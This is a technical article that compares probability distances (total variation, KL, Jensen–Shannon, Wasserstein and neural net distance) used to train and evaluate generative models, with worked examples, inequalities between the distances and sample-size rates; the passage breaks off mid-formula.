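# Training a generative model on one probability distance and converging in a weaker one

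## Distances between distributions and the problem of training on a sample

A generative model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that learns from existing data to produce new examples of the same kind, such as images or text. Its output distribution gives the probability of each thing it might produce. Training adjusts the network's parameters to bring this distribution close to the one behind the real data. Statisticians have many ways to measure how close two distributions are. These measures can give very different results, and training often reduces a different measure from the one a user of the model would care about.

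P is the unknown data distribution. The developer has only n training examples, drawn independently from P, and the empirical distribution P_n puts weight 1/n on each. A generator is a function, usually a neural network, that turns random noise into samples, and Q is the distribution of those samples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that if the noise has far fewer dimensions than the data, Q sits on a thin surface inside the data space and may have no density at all. For example, a generator might turn 100 random numbers into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which consists of 12,288 numbers. Some of the distances below behave strangely in such cases.

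### Four distances

The four most important distances are defined below for distributions on a finite set of points, with probabilities p(x) and q(x). For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

- Total variation: TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|
- Kullback–Leibler divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the even mixture of P and Q
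- Wasserstein distance: W1(P, Q) = min over transport plans of the average distance that mass travels

TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. KL and JS are both computed from density ratios. KL is not symmetric and can be infinite, while JS is symmetric and never exceeds log 2. A transport plan, in the definition of W1, is a rule for moving the probability mass of P so that it ends up distributed as Q. W2 uses the root mean squared distance the mass moves instead of the average.

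A small example shows how much they can differ. Let P put weight 1/2 on the point 0, 1/4 on the point 1 and 1/4 on the point 2, and take three candidate generators.

| Generator | Weights on 0, 1, 2 | TV | KL(P‖Q) | JS | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q_A | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| Q_B | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.50 |
| Q_C | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.25 | infinite | 0.108 | 0.25 |

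The three are equally good by total variation, since each has a quarter of its probability in the wrong place. Q_B is the worst by W1, because its misplaced quarter has to move two steps instead of one. Q_C is the worst by KL, which is infinite because Q_C never produces the point 2. This failure, in which a generator leaves out some kinds of example altogether, is called mode dropping. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states more generally that minimising KL(P‖Q) forces a model to put some probability wherever the data have any. The direction of the divergence matters a great deal, since the reverse divergence KL(Q_C‖P) is only 0.347.

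If the third point moves from 2 to 100, TV, KL and JS stay the same for all the generators because none of the probabilities has changed, but W1 for Q_B rises from 0.5 to 25.

### Distances from test functions

Another way to compare P and Q is to pick a function f, average it under each, and look at the gap. An integral probability metric (IPM) is the largest such gap over a chosen class F of test functions:

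d_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(x)]|

Here E_P[f(x)] is the average of f over draws from P. Zhao describes the choice of F as setting the resolution of the comparison, and different choices of F produce some of the distances above.

Suppose first that F contains every function with values between 0 and 1. The gap, Σ f(x)(p(x) − q(x)), is largest when f is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 everywhere else. Such an f marks out an event, so the IPM is total variation. (Functions between −1 and 1 give twice this value, and some authors call the doubled number total variation.) In *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) proved that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that is both an IPM and a member of the family built from density ratios, so KL and JS are not IPMs.

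Now suppose F is the set of 1-Lipschitz functions, those whose value changes by no more than the distance between the two inputs. Then the IPM is W1. Under any transport plan, moving a unit of mass from x to y changes the average of f by at most the distance from x to y, so no 1-Lipschitz function can have a gap larger than the plan's cost. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, some 1-Lipschitz function has a gap equal to the cost of the optimal plan. For Q_B above, f(x) = −x is such a function. Its average is −0.75 under P and −1.25 under Q_B, a gap of 0.5.

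Finally, let F be the set of functions that a neural network of some fixed size can compute. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) named the resulting distance the neural net distance, or neural distance for short, in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. How much it can detect depends on the network. For example, a generator with weights 1/4, 3/4 and 0 on the points 0, 1 and 2 has mean 3/4, the same as P's. A network with no hidden layer computes only functions of the form ax + b, so it can compare only means, and the neural distance is zero even though the total variation is 1/2. Adding one hidden unit that computes max(x − 1, 0) raises the distance to at least 1/4.

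Two more IPMs are common in this literature. The bounded Lipschitz distance uses test functions that are bounded and Lipschitz. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses functions built from a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between points. A formula gives the maximum for MMD, so no search is needed.

### How three families of model train

Maximum likelihood, the oldest method, needs a model whose density q(x) can be computed. Training adjusts the parameters to maximise the average of log q(x) over the training examples. Since KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log p(x)] − E_P[log q(x)] and the first term does not depend on the model, maximising the average log likelihood under P is the same as minimising KL(P‖Q). Training on examples replaces the average over P with the average over the sample. Autoregressive models, which include most language models, compute q(x) by multiplying the probabilities of successive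 pieces, each given the pieces before it. Normalising flows use invertible networks and compute the density with a change-of-variables formula.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) does without the density. It pairs the generator with a discriminator D, a second network that takes in a sample and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training alternates between two updates. One adjusts the discriminator to raise the quantity

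V = E_P[log D(x)] + E_Q[log(1 − D(x))],

which is high when D gives high scores to real samples and low scores to generated ones. The other adjusts the generator to lower V. To find what distance this contest minimises, suppose that D could be any function at all. Then one can choose the best output d separately at each point x, by maximising p(x) log d + q(x) log(1 − d). The answer is d = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and substituting it back gives V = 2 JS(P, Q) − log 4. With a perfect discriminator, then, generator training is minimisation of the JS divergence. Real discriminators are not perfect. As *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) puts the matter, the actual objective is an approximation in which the functions that one network can compute stand in for all functions with values in [0,1].

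The Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, keeps the adversarial training of the original GAN but bases it on W1. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, started from the dual form of W1. They replaced the discriminator with a critic, a network f that outputs any real number, and trained it to widen the gap E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(x)] while training the generator to narrow it. The critic must be Lipschitz for this gap to be related to W1, so they clipped each of its weights to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after every update. Clipping makes the critic K-Lipschitz for some unknown constant K, so at best the procedure estimates K times W1. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to impose the constraint. Later variants instead penalise the size of the critic's gradient, which controls its slope near the sampled points but does not guarantee a bound everywhere.

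Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training adds a random amount of Gaussian noise to a real example and fits a network by squared error to predict the added noise. The best possible prediction determines the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data at that noise level. To generate an example, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to move towards clean data in many small steps. Flow models are closely related. They fit a velocity field that carries noise to data along smooth paths, again by squared error. Both losses are average squared errors and don't look like distances between P and Q, but they are connected to KL. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, describes the score-matching loss as a computable upper bound on KL(P‖Q), which developers use because they can't compute the density itself. *Rethinking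 the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) goes further and treats denoising, score matching and flow matching as equivalent forms of maximum likelihood. Its derivation follows how the KL divergence between data and model changes as noise is added to both.

### Stronger and weaker distances

Distance A is stronger than distance B, and B weaker than A, if convergence to zero in A implies convergence to zero in B but not the reverse. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with two parallel lines. Let P be uniform on a vertical segment in the plane, and let Q be uniform on the same segment shifted sideways by θ. Then W1(P, Q) is |θ|. Whenever θ is not zero, the segments share no points, so the total variation is 1, JS is log 2 and KL is infinite. As θ shrinks to zero, Q therefore converges to P in W1 but not in the other three.

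The same paper orders the distances on a bounded data space: KL is strongest, TV and JS come next and are equivalent to each other, and W1 is weakest. This ordering concerns limits, so a sequence of distributions that converges in a stronger distance also converges in a weaker one. A weaker distance need not be a smaller number. In the table above, Q_B has a W1 of 0.5 and a TV of 0.25, and measuring the data in millimetres instead of metres would multiply W1 by a thousand without changing TV. The ordering also doesn't give a rate. The stronger distance may have to become extremely small before the weaker one is even moderately small, so the ordering alone doesn't guarantee that a finite training budget will be enough to make the weaker distance small.

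Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) note in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* that enlarging an IPM's class of test functions cannot decrease the distance. So if one discriminator class contains another, the larger class gives a neural distance at least as large.

### The exact, the sampled and the optimised distance

The distances so far have been exact, meaning between P and Q. Training has no access to P, so it can only reduce the sampled distance, the one between P_n and Q, and the two distances can differ a lot. Suppose four draws from the three-point P give the training set 0, 0, 0 and 1. (Four draws miss the point 2 about 32 percent of the time.) A generator that reproduces the training set, with weights 3/4, 1/4 and 0, has a sampled distance of zero by every measure in the table. Its exact TV is 0.25, its exact W1 is 0.5 and its exact KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

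Makridakis observes that if Q could be any distribution, the minimiser of the sampled distance would always be P_n, a copy of the training data, however large the sample. On his account, a model's ability to generalise depends on the limits of what its network can produce. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as TV, W1 and the IPMs all do, the exact and sampled distances differ by at most d(P, P_n), the distance from the data distribution to its sample. How fast this bound falls as n grows varies greatly from one distance to another.

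The optimiser works with an approximation of the sampled distance, the optimised distance. A WGAN makes this approximation in three ways. It replaces P_n and Q with two batches, of 64 real and 64 generated images in the original experiments. It replaces the set of all 1-Lipschitz functions with one network that, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), only "approximately satisfies" the constraint. And it replaces the best critic that the network could represent with the current one, which has had five updates since the generator last changed. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the critic's estimate tracked image quality well, but said that the critic's finite capacity made it hard to know how close the estimate was to the true W1, and that the unknown scaling factor made it hard to compare models with different critics.

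Maximum likelihood uses a different approximation. The sampled KL divergence, KL(P_n‖Q), cannot serve as a training target when Q has a density, because P_n is a set of isolated points and the divergence is infinite for every such Q. Training instead minimises the average of −log q(x) over the examples. The expected value of this loss under P exceeds KL(P‖Q) by the entropy of P, which is unknown, so a developer can see the loss fall without knowing how far it is from its minimum.

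Theorists differ on which distributions to replace with samples. Zhang and colleagues keep Q exact and replace only P. Arora and colleagues replace both, and say that a generator generalises under a distance d when d(P, Q) is within a small error of the distance between the two samples. The two-sample version is closer to practice, since programs generally evaluate Q through its samples too, and *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) also takes it as the quantity that GAN training uses. In either version, a trained model can be far from P because the network cannot represent anything better, the sample misrepresents P, or the optimiser stopped short of the minimum.

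Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the metric that training optimises from the metric used to evaluate the outcome. They object that treating the two as the same, as earlier analyses mostly did, favours small discriminators, because a small discriminator is an easy test. The problem is then whether a small optimised value of one distance A implies a small exact value of another distance B between P and Q. The inference goes from optimised A to sampled A, then to exact A, and finally to exact B, and it can fail at any step. The requirements conflict, because a larger class of test functions makes a small exact A more informative about B but also makes it harder to tell from n examples whether the exact A is small.

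## When convergence in one exact distance carries over to another

The last inference in that chain, from exact A to exact B, depends only on how much a bound on one distance between P and Q implies about another when both distributions are fully known. It involves neither samples nor an optimiser. For the common distances, the implications are mostly short inequalities, and *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) collects the ones that link ten distances. Unlike the ordering by limits, these inequalities also give rates.

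### From stronger distances to weaker ones

Let D be the diameter of the data space, the largest distance between any two of its points. At every point x the two distributions share the smaller of p(x) and q(x), and this shared mass adds up to 1 − TV(P, Q). A transport plan can leave the shared mass where it is. That leaves a mass of TV(P, Q) to move, and none of it travels further than D. The best plan costs no more than this one, so

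W1(P, Q) ≤ D · TV(P, Q).

In the three-point example, D is 2 and Q_B has a TV of 0.25, so its W1 of 0.5 equals the limit of D · TV. Carnegie Mellon University's *Statistical OT Lecture 2* uses the same plan to show that W2² is at most D² · TV. The bound on W2 shrinks more slowly as TV falls. A TV of 0.01 guarantees a W1 of at most 0.01 D but a W2 of at most 0.1 D.

Pinsker's inequality connects KL to total variation:

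TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2).

TV is symmetric, so the smaller of the two KL divergences can go on the right. For Q_C, which drops a mode, KL(P‖Q_C) is infinite and useless, but the reverse divergence of 0.347 gives a TV of at most 0.42. (The true value is 0.25.)

Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once KL reaches 2, because its upper bound on TV is then at least 1, and TV never exceeds 1. KL easily gets this large in high dimensions because it adds up over independent coordinates. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 dimensions. If these are independent Gaussian coordinates and the generator gets every mean wrong by 0.045 standard deviations, each coordinate contributes a KL of only about 0.001, but the total KL is about 12 and the TV is 0.99. W1 is about 5 standard deviations, which is small compared with the typical distance of 157 between two independent draws.

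JS converges to zero exactly when TV does, because each bounds the other. The mixture M lies halfway between P and Q, so its TV from each is half of TV(P, Q), and applying Pinsker's inequality to both halves of the JS formula gives JS ≥ TV²/2. JS is also at most TV · log 2, since the shared mass adds nothing and the rest adds at most log 2 per unit.

The neural distance comes last. Suppose every network f in the discriminator class is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Then f/L is 1-Lipschitz, and by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality its gap is at most W1. Multiplying by L and taking the largest gap over the class gives

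d_F(P, Q) ≤ L · W1(P, Q).

Zhang and colleagues state a version of this with the bounded Lipschitz distance in place of W1. The result depends on L, which can be very large. A network of ten layers, each of which can stretch distances by a factor of 2, may have an L of 1,024. If the weights are unlimited, no finite L holds for every choice of weights. A single logistic unit, if steep enough, can output nearly 0 at one point and nearly 1 at another, however close the points are. A neural distance with unlimited weights therefore need not be weaker than W1.

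Putting the pieces together, on a space of diameter D,

d_F ≤ L · W1 ≤ L · D · TV ≤ L · D · √(KL/2).

This adds rates to the ordering theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues and places the neural distance at the bottom of the ordering. Their theorem also shows that on a compact space (for ordinary Euclidean data, a closed and bounded one), convergence in W1 is the same as weak convergence, in which the average of every bounded continuous function under Q_n approaches its average under P.

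The constants in these bounds can make them too loose to be useful in practice. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the diameter of the space of 64 by 64 colour images is √12,288, or about 111. A KL of 0.02 guarantees a TV of at most 0.1 and hence a W1 of at most about 11. Changing every pixel value in every image by 0.1 would also produce a W1 of about 11. The guarantee is this loose because a TV of 0.1 allows a tenth of the images to be anything.

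### Unbounded data

Convergence in TV implies convergence in W1 on a bounded space, such as the range of pixel values, but not on an unbounded one, which is where incomes, insurance losses and Gaussian noise lie. Let P put all its mass at 0, and let Q_n move a mass of 1/n to the point n². The TV is 1/n, and KL(P‖Q_n) is close to 1/n, but W1 is n² × 1/n = n because it multiplies the mass by the distance moved. As n grows, TV and KL go to zero while W1 goes to infinity. Gibbs and Su cite a less extreme example from R. M. Dudley, in which the mass moves only to n. W1 then equals 1 for every n, even though Q_n converges weakly to P.

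One repair is to weight the total variation by distance from the origin. *Gaussian-Smooth Optimal Transport* (2020) uses the bound

W1(P, Q) ≤ ∫ |x| · |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

The weighted bound holds because we can move all of P's surplus mass to the origin and then out to the places where Q has more mass than P. In the example with n², the weighted distance is n, the same as W1. Convergence in TV also carries over to W1 on an unbounded space if the tails are limited. If the mean squared distance from the origin is at most m under both distributions, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the weighted bound into W1 ≤ 2√(m · TV), which gives convergence only at a square-root rate. The inequality between W1 and the neural distance doesn't require a bounded space either.

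### Why the reverse inequalities fail

A small total variation (TV) distance does not guarantee a small KL(P‖Q), which is infinite whenever the generator's distribution Q drops a mode of P. If P is uniform on n kinds of example and the generator omits one but produces the others equally often, the TV distance is only 1/n. The reverse divergence KL(Q‖P) is log(n/(n − 1)), which is roughly 1/n when n is large.

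KL can take longer to converge than total variation, even when every distance eventually reaches zero. Gibbs and Su report an example of Su's with n coordinates, each of which can take 2^n values. All start at zero, and at random times the process picks one coordinate and redraws it uniformly. Total variation from the uniform distribution becomes small after at most about n log n steps, whereas KL takes 2n log n. KL takes longer because of the last few coordinates that the process has not yet redrawn. Total variation depends only on the probability that such a coordinate remains, but KL multiplies that probability by the log of the number of values a coordinate can take, which is n log 2.

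Convergence in W1 does not imply convergence in total variation (TV). The clearest example is the parallel segments of Arjovsky and colleagues, whose TV stays at 1 however small W1 becomes. (Because TV is constant there, gradient descent cannot use it to bring the segments together.) TV is also 1 whenever one distribution has a density and the other lies on a set of zero volume. Gibbs and Su give the example of a standardised binomial distribution, which approaches the Gaussian as the number of trials grows but always has a TV of 1 from it. A generator whose samples lie on a thin surface also has a TV of 1 from any data distribution with a density.

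A reverse bound holds on a finite set. If distinct points are at least δ apart, every unit of misplaced mass has to travel at least δ, so TV ≤ W1/δ. Digital images form a finite set. With 256 levels per colour, δ is 1/255, so TV is at most 255 times W1. But this bound gives no information until W1 falls below 0.004, in a space that is 111 across. *Wasserstein and total variation distance between marginals of Lévy processes* (2017) notes that W1 equals TV on a discrete set if any two different points count as distance 1 apart. If a developer measured distances between sentences that way, W1 would be no weaker than TV.

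Requiring the distributions to have densities is not enough to prevent these failures. Let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let Q_k have the density 1 + cos(2πkx), which oscillates k times over the interval. The neural distance here uses networks consisting of a single rectified linear unit, max(±x + b, 0), which have slope at most 1.

| Ripples k | TV | W1 | Neural distance, one unit |
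|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.0507 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.0101 | 0.000507 |
| 100 | 0.318 | 0.00101 | 0.00000507 |

The exact values are 1/π for TV, 1/(π²k) for W1 and 1/(2π²k²) for the neural distance. Finer ripples leave the amount of misplaced mass unchanged, so TV stays constant, as does KL(P‖Q_k) at 0.693. W1 shrinks like 1/k because the mass only has to move from each crest to the next trough. The neural distance shrinks like 1/k² because the single unit has one kink and averages over all the ripples on either side of it. W1 is 2k times the neural distance, so no fixed constant can bound their ratio for all k.

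Linear discriminators, which compare only means, do even worse. They cannot distinguish a standard Gaussian from a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, because both have mean 0. The TV between the two distributions is 1, and W1 is about 0.54. Adding x² and x³ as features does not help, because both distributions have variance 1 and third moment 0. The first moment that differs is the fourth, which is 3 for the Gaussian and 1 for the two-point distribution.

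Matching more moments does help on a bounded interval. Carnegie Mellon University's notes give a result of Weihao Kong and Greg Valiant for distributions on [−1, 1], by which W1 is at most a constant times

1/r + 3^r · (sum of the differences in the first r moments).

The proof approximates each 1-Lipschitz function by a polynomial of degree r, with error of order 1/r and coefficients as large as 3^r. If the first ten moments match exactly, W1 is of order 0.1. If they match only approximately, the coefficients multiply their differences by up to 3^10, which adds a second error term. The differences must add up to less than about 0.000002 for this term to be as small as the first.

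### A general theorem on adversarial objectives

These examples might suggest that each new GAN objective needs its own analysis. Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, found a property that many of them share. They define an adversarial divergence as

τ(P‖Q) = sup over f in F of E[f(x, y)], with x drawn from P and y independently from Q,

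where F is any non-empty set of bounded continuous functions of two points. Suitable choices of F give the original GAN objective, its generalisations to other density-ratio divergences (f-GANs), MMD, the WGAN objective with or without a gradient penalty, and some regularised forms of optimal transport.

The theorem applies to any compact metric space. If τ(P‖Q_n) approaches its minimum, then Q_n converges weakly to the set of distributions that attain the minimum. Because the space is compact, any sequence of distributions on it has a subsequence with a weak limit. Because the functions in F are continuous, the objective at that weak limit is no greater than the limit of its values along the subsequence. Those values approach the minimum, so the weak limit attains it.

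The theorem's conclusion depends on which distributions minimise the divergence. Liu and colleagues call a divergence strict if the target P is always its unique minimiser, and for a strict divergence the theorem gives weak convergence to P. On a compact space, weak convergence is equivalent to convergence in W1, so every strict adversarial divergence is at least as strong as W1. W1 is therefore one of the weakest strict adversarial divergences, as is MMD with a rich enough kernel. In practice, a developer who drives any strict objective to its minimum also drives W1 to zero.

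Limited discriminators can make an objective non-strict. Liu and colleagues studied f-GANs whose discriminators are linear combinations of fixed features, and showed that the minimisers are exactly the distributions whose feature averages match those of P, whichever f-divergence the objective came from. So although KL and JS are stronger than W1, their versions restricted to linear discriminators have the same minimisers, which may include distributions far from P. With neural discriminators that end in a linear layer, under some conditions on the activations and the divergence, the minimisers are the distributions on which every network in the class has the same average output as on P.

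Zhang and colleagues found that this problem is surprisingly easy to avoid. For a neural distance to be zero only when P = Q, linear combinations of the discriminators must be able to approximate every bounded continuous function, but the individual discriminators need not. On a compact space, discriminators that are each a single rectified linear unit with bounded weights meet this condition, because sums of such units are universal approximators. Zhang and colleagues also prove, without assuming a compact space, that convergence in a neural distance that meets this condition implies weak convergence.

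So the one-unit distance in the ripple table is topologically equivalent to W1, despite the factor of 2k between them. When one goes to zero, so does the other, but their rates can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Liu and colleagues' theorem also covers only limits, not rates.

### What smoothness restores

Total variation (TV) did not go to zero in the ripple example because the ripples became finer without becoming shallower, so their slopes grew with k. If the slopes stay below a fixed bound, a small W1 distance guarantees a small TV distance. The proof blurs both distributions and compares them in three stages.

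Let P_h be the distribution of a draw from P plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation h, and define Q_h in the same way. By the triangle inequality,

TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P, P_h) + TV(P_h, Q_h) + TV(Q_h, Q).

The outer terms measure how much blurring changes each density. Let S(p) = ∫ |p′(x)| dx, the total amount by which the density rises and falls. Shifting a density by u changes it by at most |u| · S(p)/2 in total variation. Blurring averages over shifts with a mean size of about 0.8h, so TV(P, P_h) is at most 0.4 · h · S(p), and likewise for Q.

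For the middle term, take the best transport plan between P and Q. It pairs points y of P with points z of Q, and blurring turns each pair into two Gaussian bumps centred |y − z| apart. The TV between two such bumps is at most 0.4 · |y − z|/h. Averaging over the plan gives TV(P_h, Q_h) ≤ 0.4 · W1/h. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) contains this argument for general blurring kernels and credits it to Chae and Walker. Adding the three terms, with B = S(p) + S(q),

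TV(P, Q) ≤ 0.4 · (hB + W1/h).

More blurring makes the middle term smaller and the outer terms larger. The best width is h = √(W1/B), which gives

TV(P, Q) ≤ 0.8 · √(B · W1).

Suppose both densities have a single peak of height 0.4, like the standard Gaussian. Each rises by 0.4 and falls by 0.4, so B is 1.6. If W1 is 0.01, the best blurring width is 0.08 and TV is at most 0.10. To guarantee a TV of 0.01, W1 must fall to 0.0001. The bound can be loose. For example, shifting the standard Gaussian by 0.01 gives a W1 of 0.01 but a TV of only 0.004. In the worst case, though, TV shrinks only as the square root of W1, as shallower ripples show. The density 1 + cos(2πkx)/k rises and falls by a total of 4 for every k. Its W1 is 1/(π²k²) and its TV is 1/(πk), which is exactly the square root of W1.

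Smoother densities give better rates. *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones* (Acciaio, Hou and Pammer, 2025) generalises Chae and Walker's bound to show that TV is at most of order W1^(s/(s+1)) when both densities have s integrable derivatives. The proof uses a blurring kernel of width h whose low-order moments vanish, which reduces the blurring error from order h to order h^s. Balancing h^s against W1/h gives the exponent. If W1 is 0.0001, the bound on TV is of order 0.01 with one derivative and 0.001 with three, before constants.

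Acciaio and colleagues needed this bound for time series, where a small W1 can be misleading. Suppose one model of a price starts at 0 and then moves to +1 or −1 with equal chance. In a second model, the price starts at +θ before a rise and at −θ before a fall. W1 between the two is only θ, but an investor who bets after seeing the starting price always wins under the second model and breaks even on average under the first. The adapted Wasserstein distance captures this difference because it allows only transport plans that do not use future values. Acciaio and colleagues proved that on a bounded space total variation controls the adapted distance, with a constant that grows only linearly in the length of the series. For smooth densities, W1 therefore controls the adapted distance too.

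High dimension weakens these guarantees. The blurring argument works in any number of dimensions if S(p) becomes the integral of the length of the gradient, but for a standard Gaussian in d dimensions that integral is about √d. In 12,288 dimensions, B is about 222. A W1 of 0.01 then gives a bound of 1.2, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. Guaranteeing a TV of at most 0.1 would require a W1 below 0.0001. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, they have no density and the argument does not apply.

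Adding Gaussian noise of a fixed width σ to both distributions avoids this problem. Only the middle term remains when comparing the noisy versions, P_σ and Q_σ, so they satisfy TV ≤ 0.4 · W1/σ with no assumption about the original densities. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (2014) gives a slightly sharper bound, in which TV is at most the probability that the noise variable lies within W1/2 of zero. Two parallel segments 0.01 apart have a TV of 1, but adding noise of width 0.1 reduces it to 0.04. However, the guarantee covers only the noisy distributions.

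On unbounded spaces, ordinary total variation does not control W1, so a full converse has to bound weighted total variation. Ivkovic and Rásonyi (2025), in *Rate estimates for weighted total variation norm in terms of Wasserstein distances*, weight the difference between the densities by 1 + |x|^p. If the densities are infinitely differentiable and decay, with all their derivatives, faster than any power of |x|, the weighted distance is at most a constant times W_q^(1−ε), for any ε between 0 and 1 and any q greater than 1. (W_q averages the qth power of the distance moved, as W2 does with the square.) This fits the earlier pattern, in which the exponent s/(s+1) approaches 1 as s grows.

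With stronger assumptions on the tails and on the Fourier transforms of the densities, Ivkovic and Rásonyi replace the power by W_q · |log W_q|^(2d+1), where d is the dimension. This is proportional to W_q except for the logarithmic factor, but that factor can be large even in low dimensions. For a W_q of one in a million, the expression is 0.0026 when d is 1 and 0.50 when d is 2, before multiplying by the constant in the bound. They leave open whether either bound holds for W1.

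## What a finite sample reveals about each distance

The inequalities between exact distances hold for any pair of distributions, including the empirical distribution P_n and a generator's output distribution Q. But Q can be close to P and still far from P_n, because P_n can be far from P. How far P_n is from P depends on which distance is used, and in total variation the gap often doesn't shrink at all with more data.

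### Total variation

Suppose that Q is continuous, meaning that it gives every single point probability zero. Let A be the event that an output exactly matches one of the n training examples. P_n gives A probability 1, since it never produces anything else. Q gives A probability 0, since A contains only finitely many points. TV cannot exceed 1, and this event already reaches it, so

TV(P_n, Q) = 1.

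The proof uses only the continuity of Q. If P is also continuous, the sampled TV is 1 both for a generator that reproduces P exactly and for one that outputs random static. In both cases, the sampled JS is log 2 and KL(P_n‖Q) is infinite. The inequality W1 ≤ D · TV still holds for P_n and Q, but it gives only W1 ≤ D, which is true of any two distributions. The triangle inequality doesn't help either, because TV(P, P_n) is also 1. Replacing Q with a sample from Q leaves these values the same, because two samples from continuous distributions almost surely have no point in common.

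A generator can lower its total variation (TV) distance from the training sample only by becoming more likely to reproduce training examples exactly. If the n examples are all different, TV(P_n, Q) equals 1 − Σ min(1/n, Q(x_i)), where P_n is the empirical distribution of the sample, Q is the generator's distribution, and Q(x_i) is the probability of reproducing example i exactly.

Data with few possible values are an exception. If there are k possible outcomes, the expected TV between P and P_n is at most ½√(k/n), so an average of 25 examples per outcome keeps it to 0.1 or less. Digital images are also finite in number, but there are about 10^29,592 possible colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Even if only a tiny fraction look like photographs, no dataset comes close to containing 25 examples of each.

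### The Wasserstein distance

W1 does fall as the sample grows, because it weights misplaced mass by how far that mass has to move. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) recounts two classical results of Dudley's. If P has a density in d dimensions, the expected W1 between P and P_n is at least of order n^(−1/d). If P is also bounded and d is greater than 2, it is at most of that order.

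A volume argument gives the lower bound. If P is uniform on the unit cube, balls of radius r around the n training examples cover a volume of at most n · V · r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. When r is chosen to make this 1/2, at least half of P's mass lies further than r from every training example, so W1(P, P_n) is at least r/2, which is proportional to n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions this bound is 0.21 for a thousand examples and 0.11 for a million. The argument holds however the n points are chosen, so every distribution on n points is at least this far from P.

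Halving an error of order n^(−1/d) takes 2^d times as much data, which is 1,024 times in ten dimensions and about 10^30 times in a hundred. Halving an error that falls as 1/√n takes four times as much data in any dimension.

For the upper bounds, Weed and Bach cut the space into smaller and smaller cells. Halving the side of the unit cube k times gives 2^(dk) cells of side 2^(−k). By chance, some cells contain too many examples and others too few, with a total excess of about √(2^(dk)/n). Moving the excess to nearby cells costs about 2^(−k) per unit of mass, so the cost at this scale is about

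2^(k(d/2 − 1)) / √n.

When d is greater than 2, this grows with k, so the smallest cells contribute the most. The refinement can stop at about one cell per example, where the contribution is n^(−1/d). In one dimension, the largest cells dominate and the rate is 1/√n. In two dimensions, every scale contributes about the same amount, which adds a logarithmic factor.

*Statistical optimal transport* (2024) contrasts this slow rate with the law of large numbers, which has the same rate in every dimension. If a statistician picks a 1-Lipschitz function before seeing the data, its sample average will be within about 1/√n of its true average. But W1 uses the 1-Lipschitz function whose sample average is furthest from its true average, and that function depends on the sample. For example, the distance from x to the nearest training example is 1-Lipschitz and equals zero on the whole training set,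 but its average under P is the typical distance from a new example to the training set, which is of order n^(−1/d).

How fast the error falls depends on the dimension of the data rather than that of the space around them. Weed and Bach measure this dimension by how many small balls it takes to cover nearly all of P's mass. If 64 by 64 colour images lay on a 20-dimensional surface, halving the error would take about a million times as much data, instead of 2^12,288 times. Weed and Bach also show that the error can fall much faster at small n than at large n. For example, if the data form ten tight clusters, the error falls as 1/√n, as it would for a distribution on ten points, until it is down to the width of a cluster.

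The rate can also depend on the density. *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (Divol, 2021) proves that W2 has the same n^(−1/d) rate as W1 if the density has an upper bound and a positive lower bound. Without these bounds, W2 can converge more slowly in low dimensions. If P puts half its mass on each of two points a distance 1 apart, one point gets about 1/√n too much of the sample's mass, so W2 is about n^(−1/4).

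If P is smooth, some estimators have a smaller W1 error than P_n. Liang (2019) considers densities on the d-dimensional unit cube with smoothness β, roughly the number of bounded derivatives, in *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric*. The best estimators have a W1 error of order n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)), while the error of P_n stays at order n^(−1/d) even when P is uniform. In ten dimensions with β = 4, halving the error takes about 12 times as much data with the best estimators, compared with 1,024 times as much with P_n.

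Liang's main result is that estimating the single number W1(P, Q) from samples is hardly easier than estimating a whole distribution. The best possible improvement is a factor of about log n / log log n. This limit holds even when one of the distributions is known to be uniform, so drawing more samples from the generator cannot make up for a shortage of real data.

*Limit Distribution Theory for the Smooth 1-Wasserstein Distance with Applications* (2021) finds that W1 converges at a rate of 1/√n in any dimension once Gaussian noise of width σ is added to both distributions. The dimension still affects the constant, through σ.

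### When a distance generalises

Written as a formula, the two-sample definition of generalisation from Arora and colleagues requires that, with high probability,

|d(P, Q) − d(P_n, Q_n)| ≤ ε,

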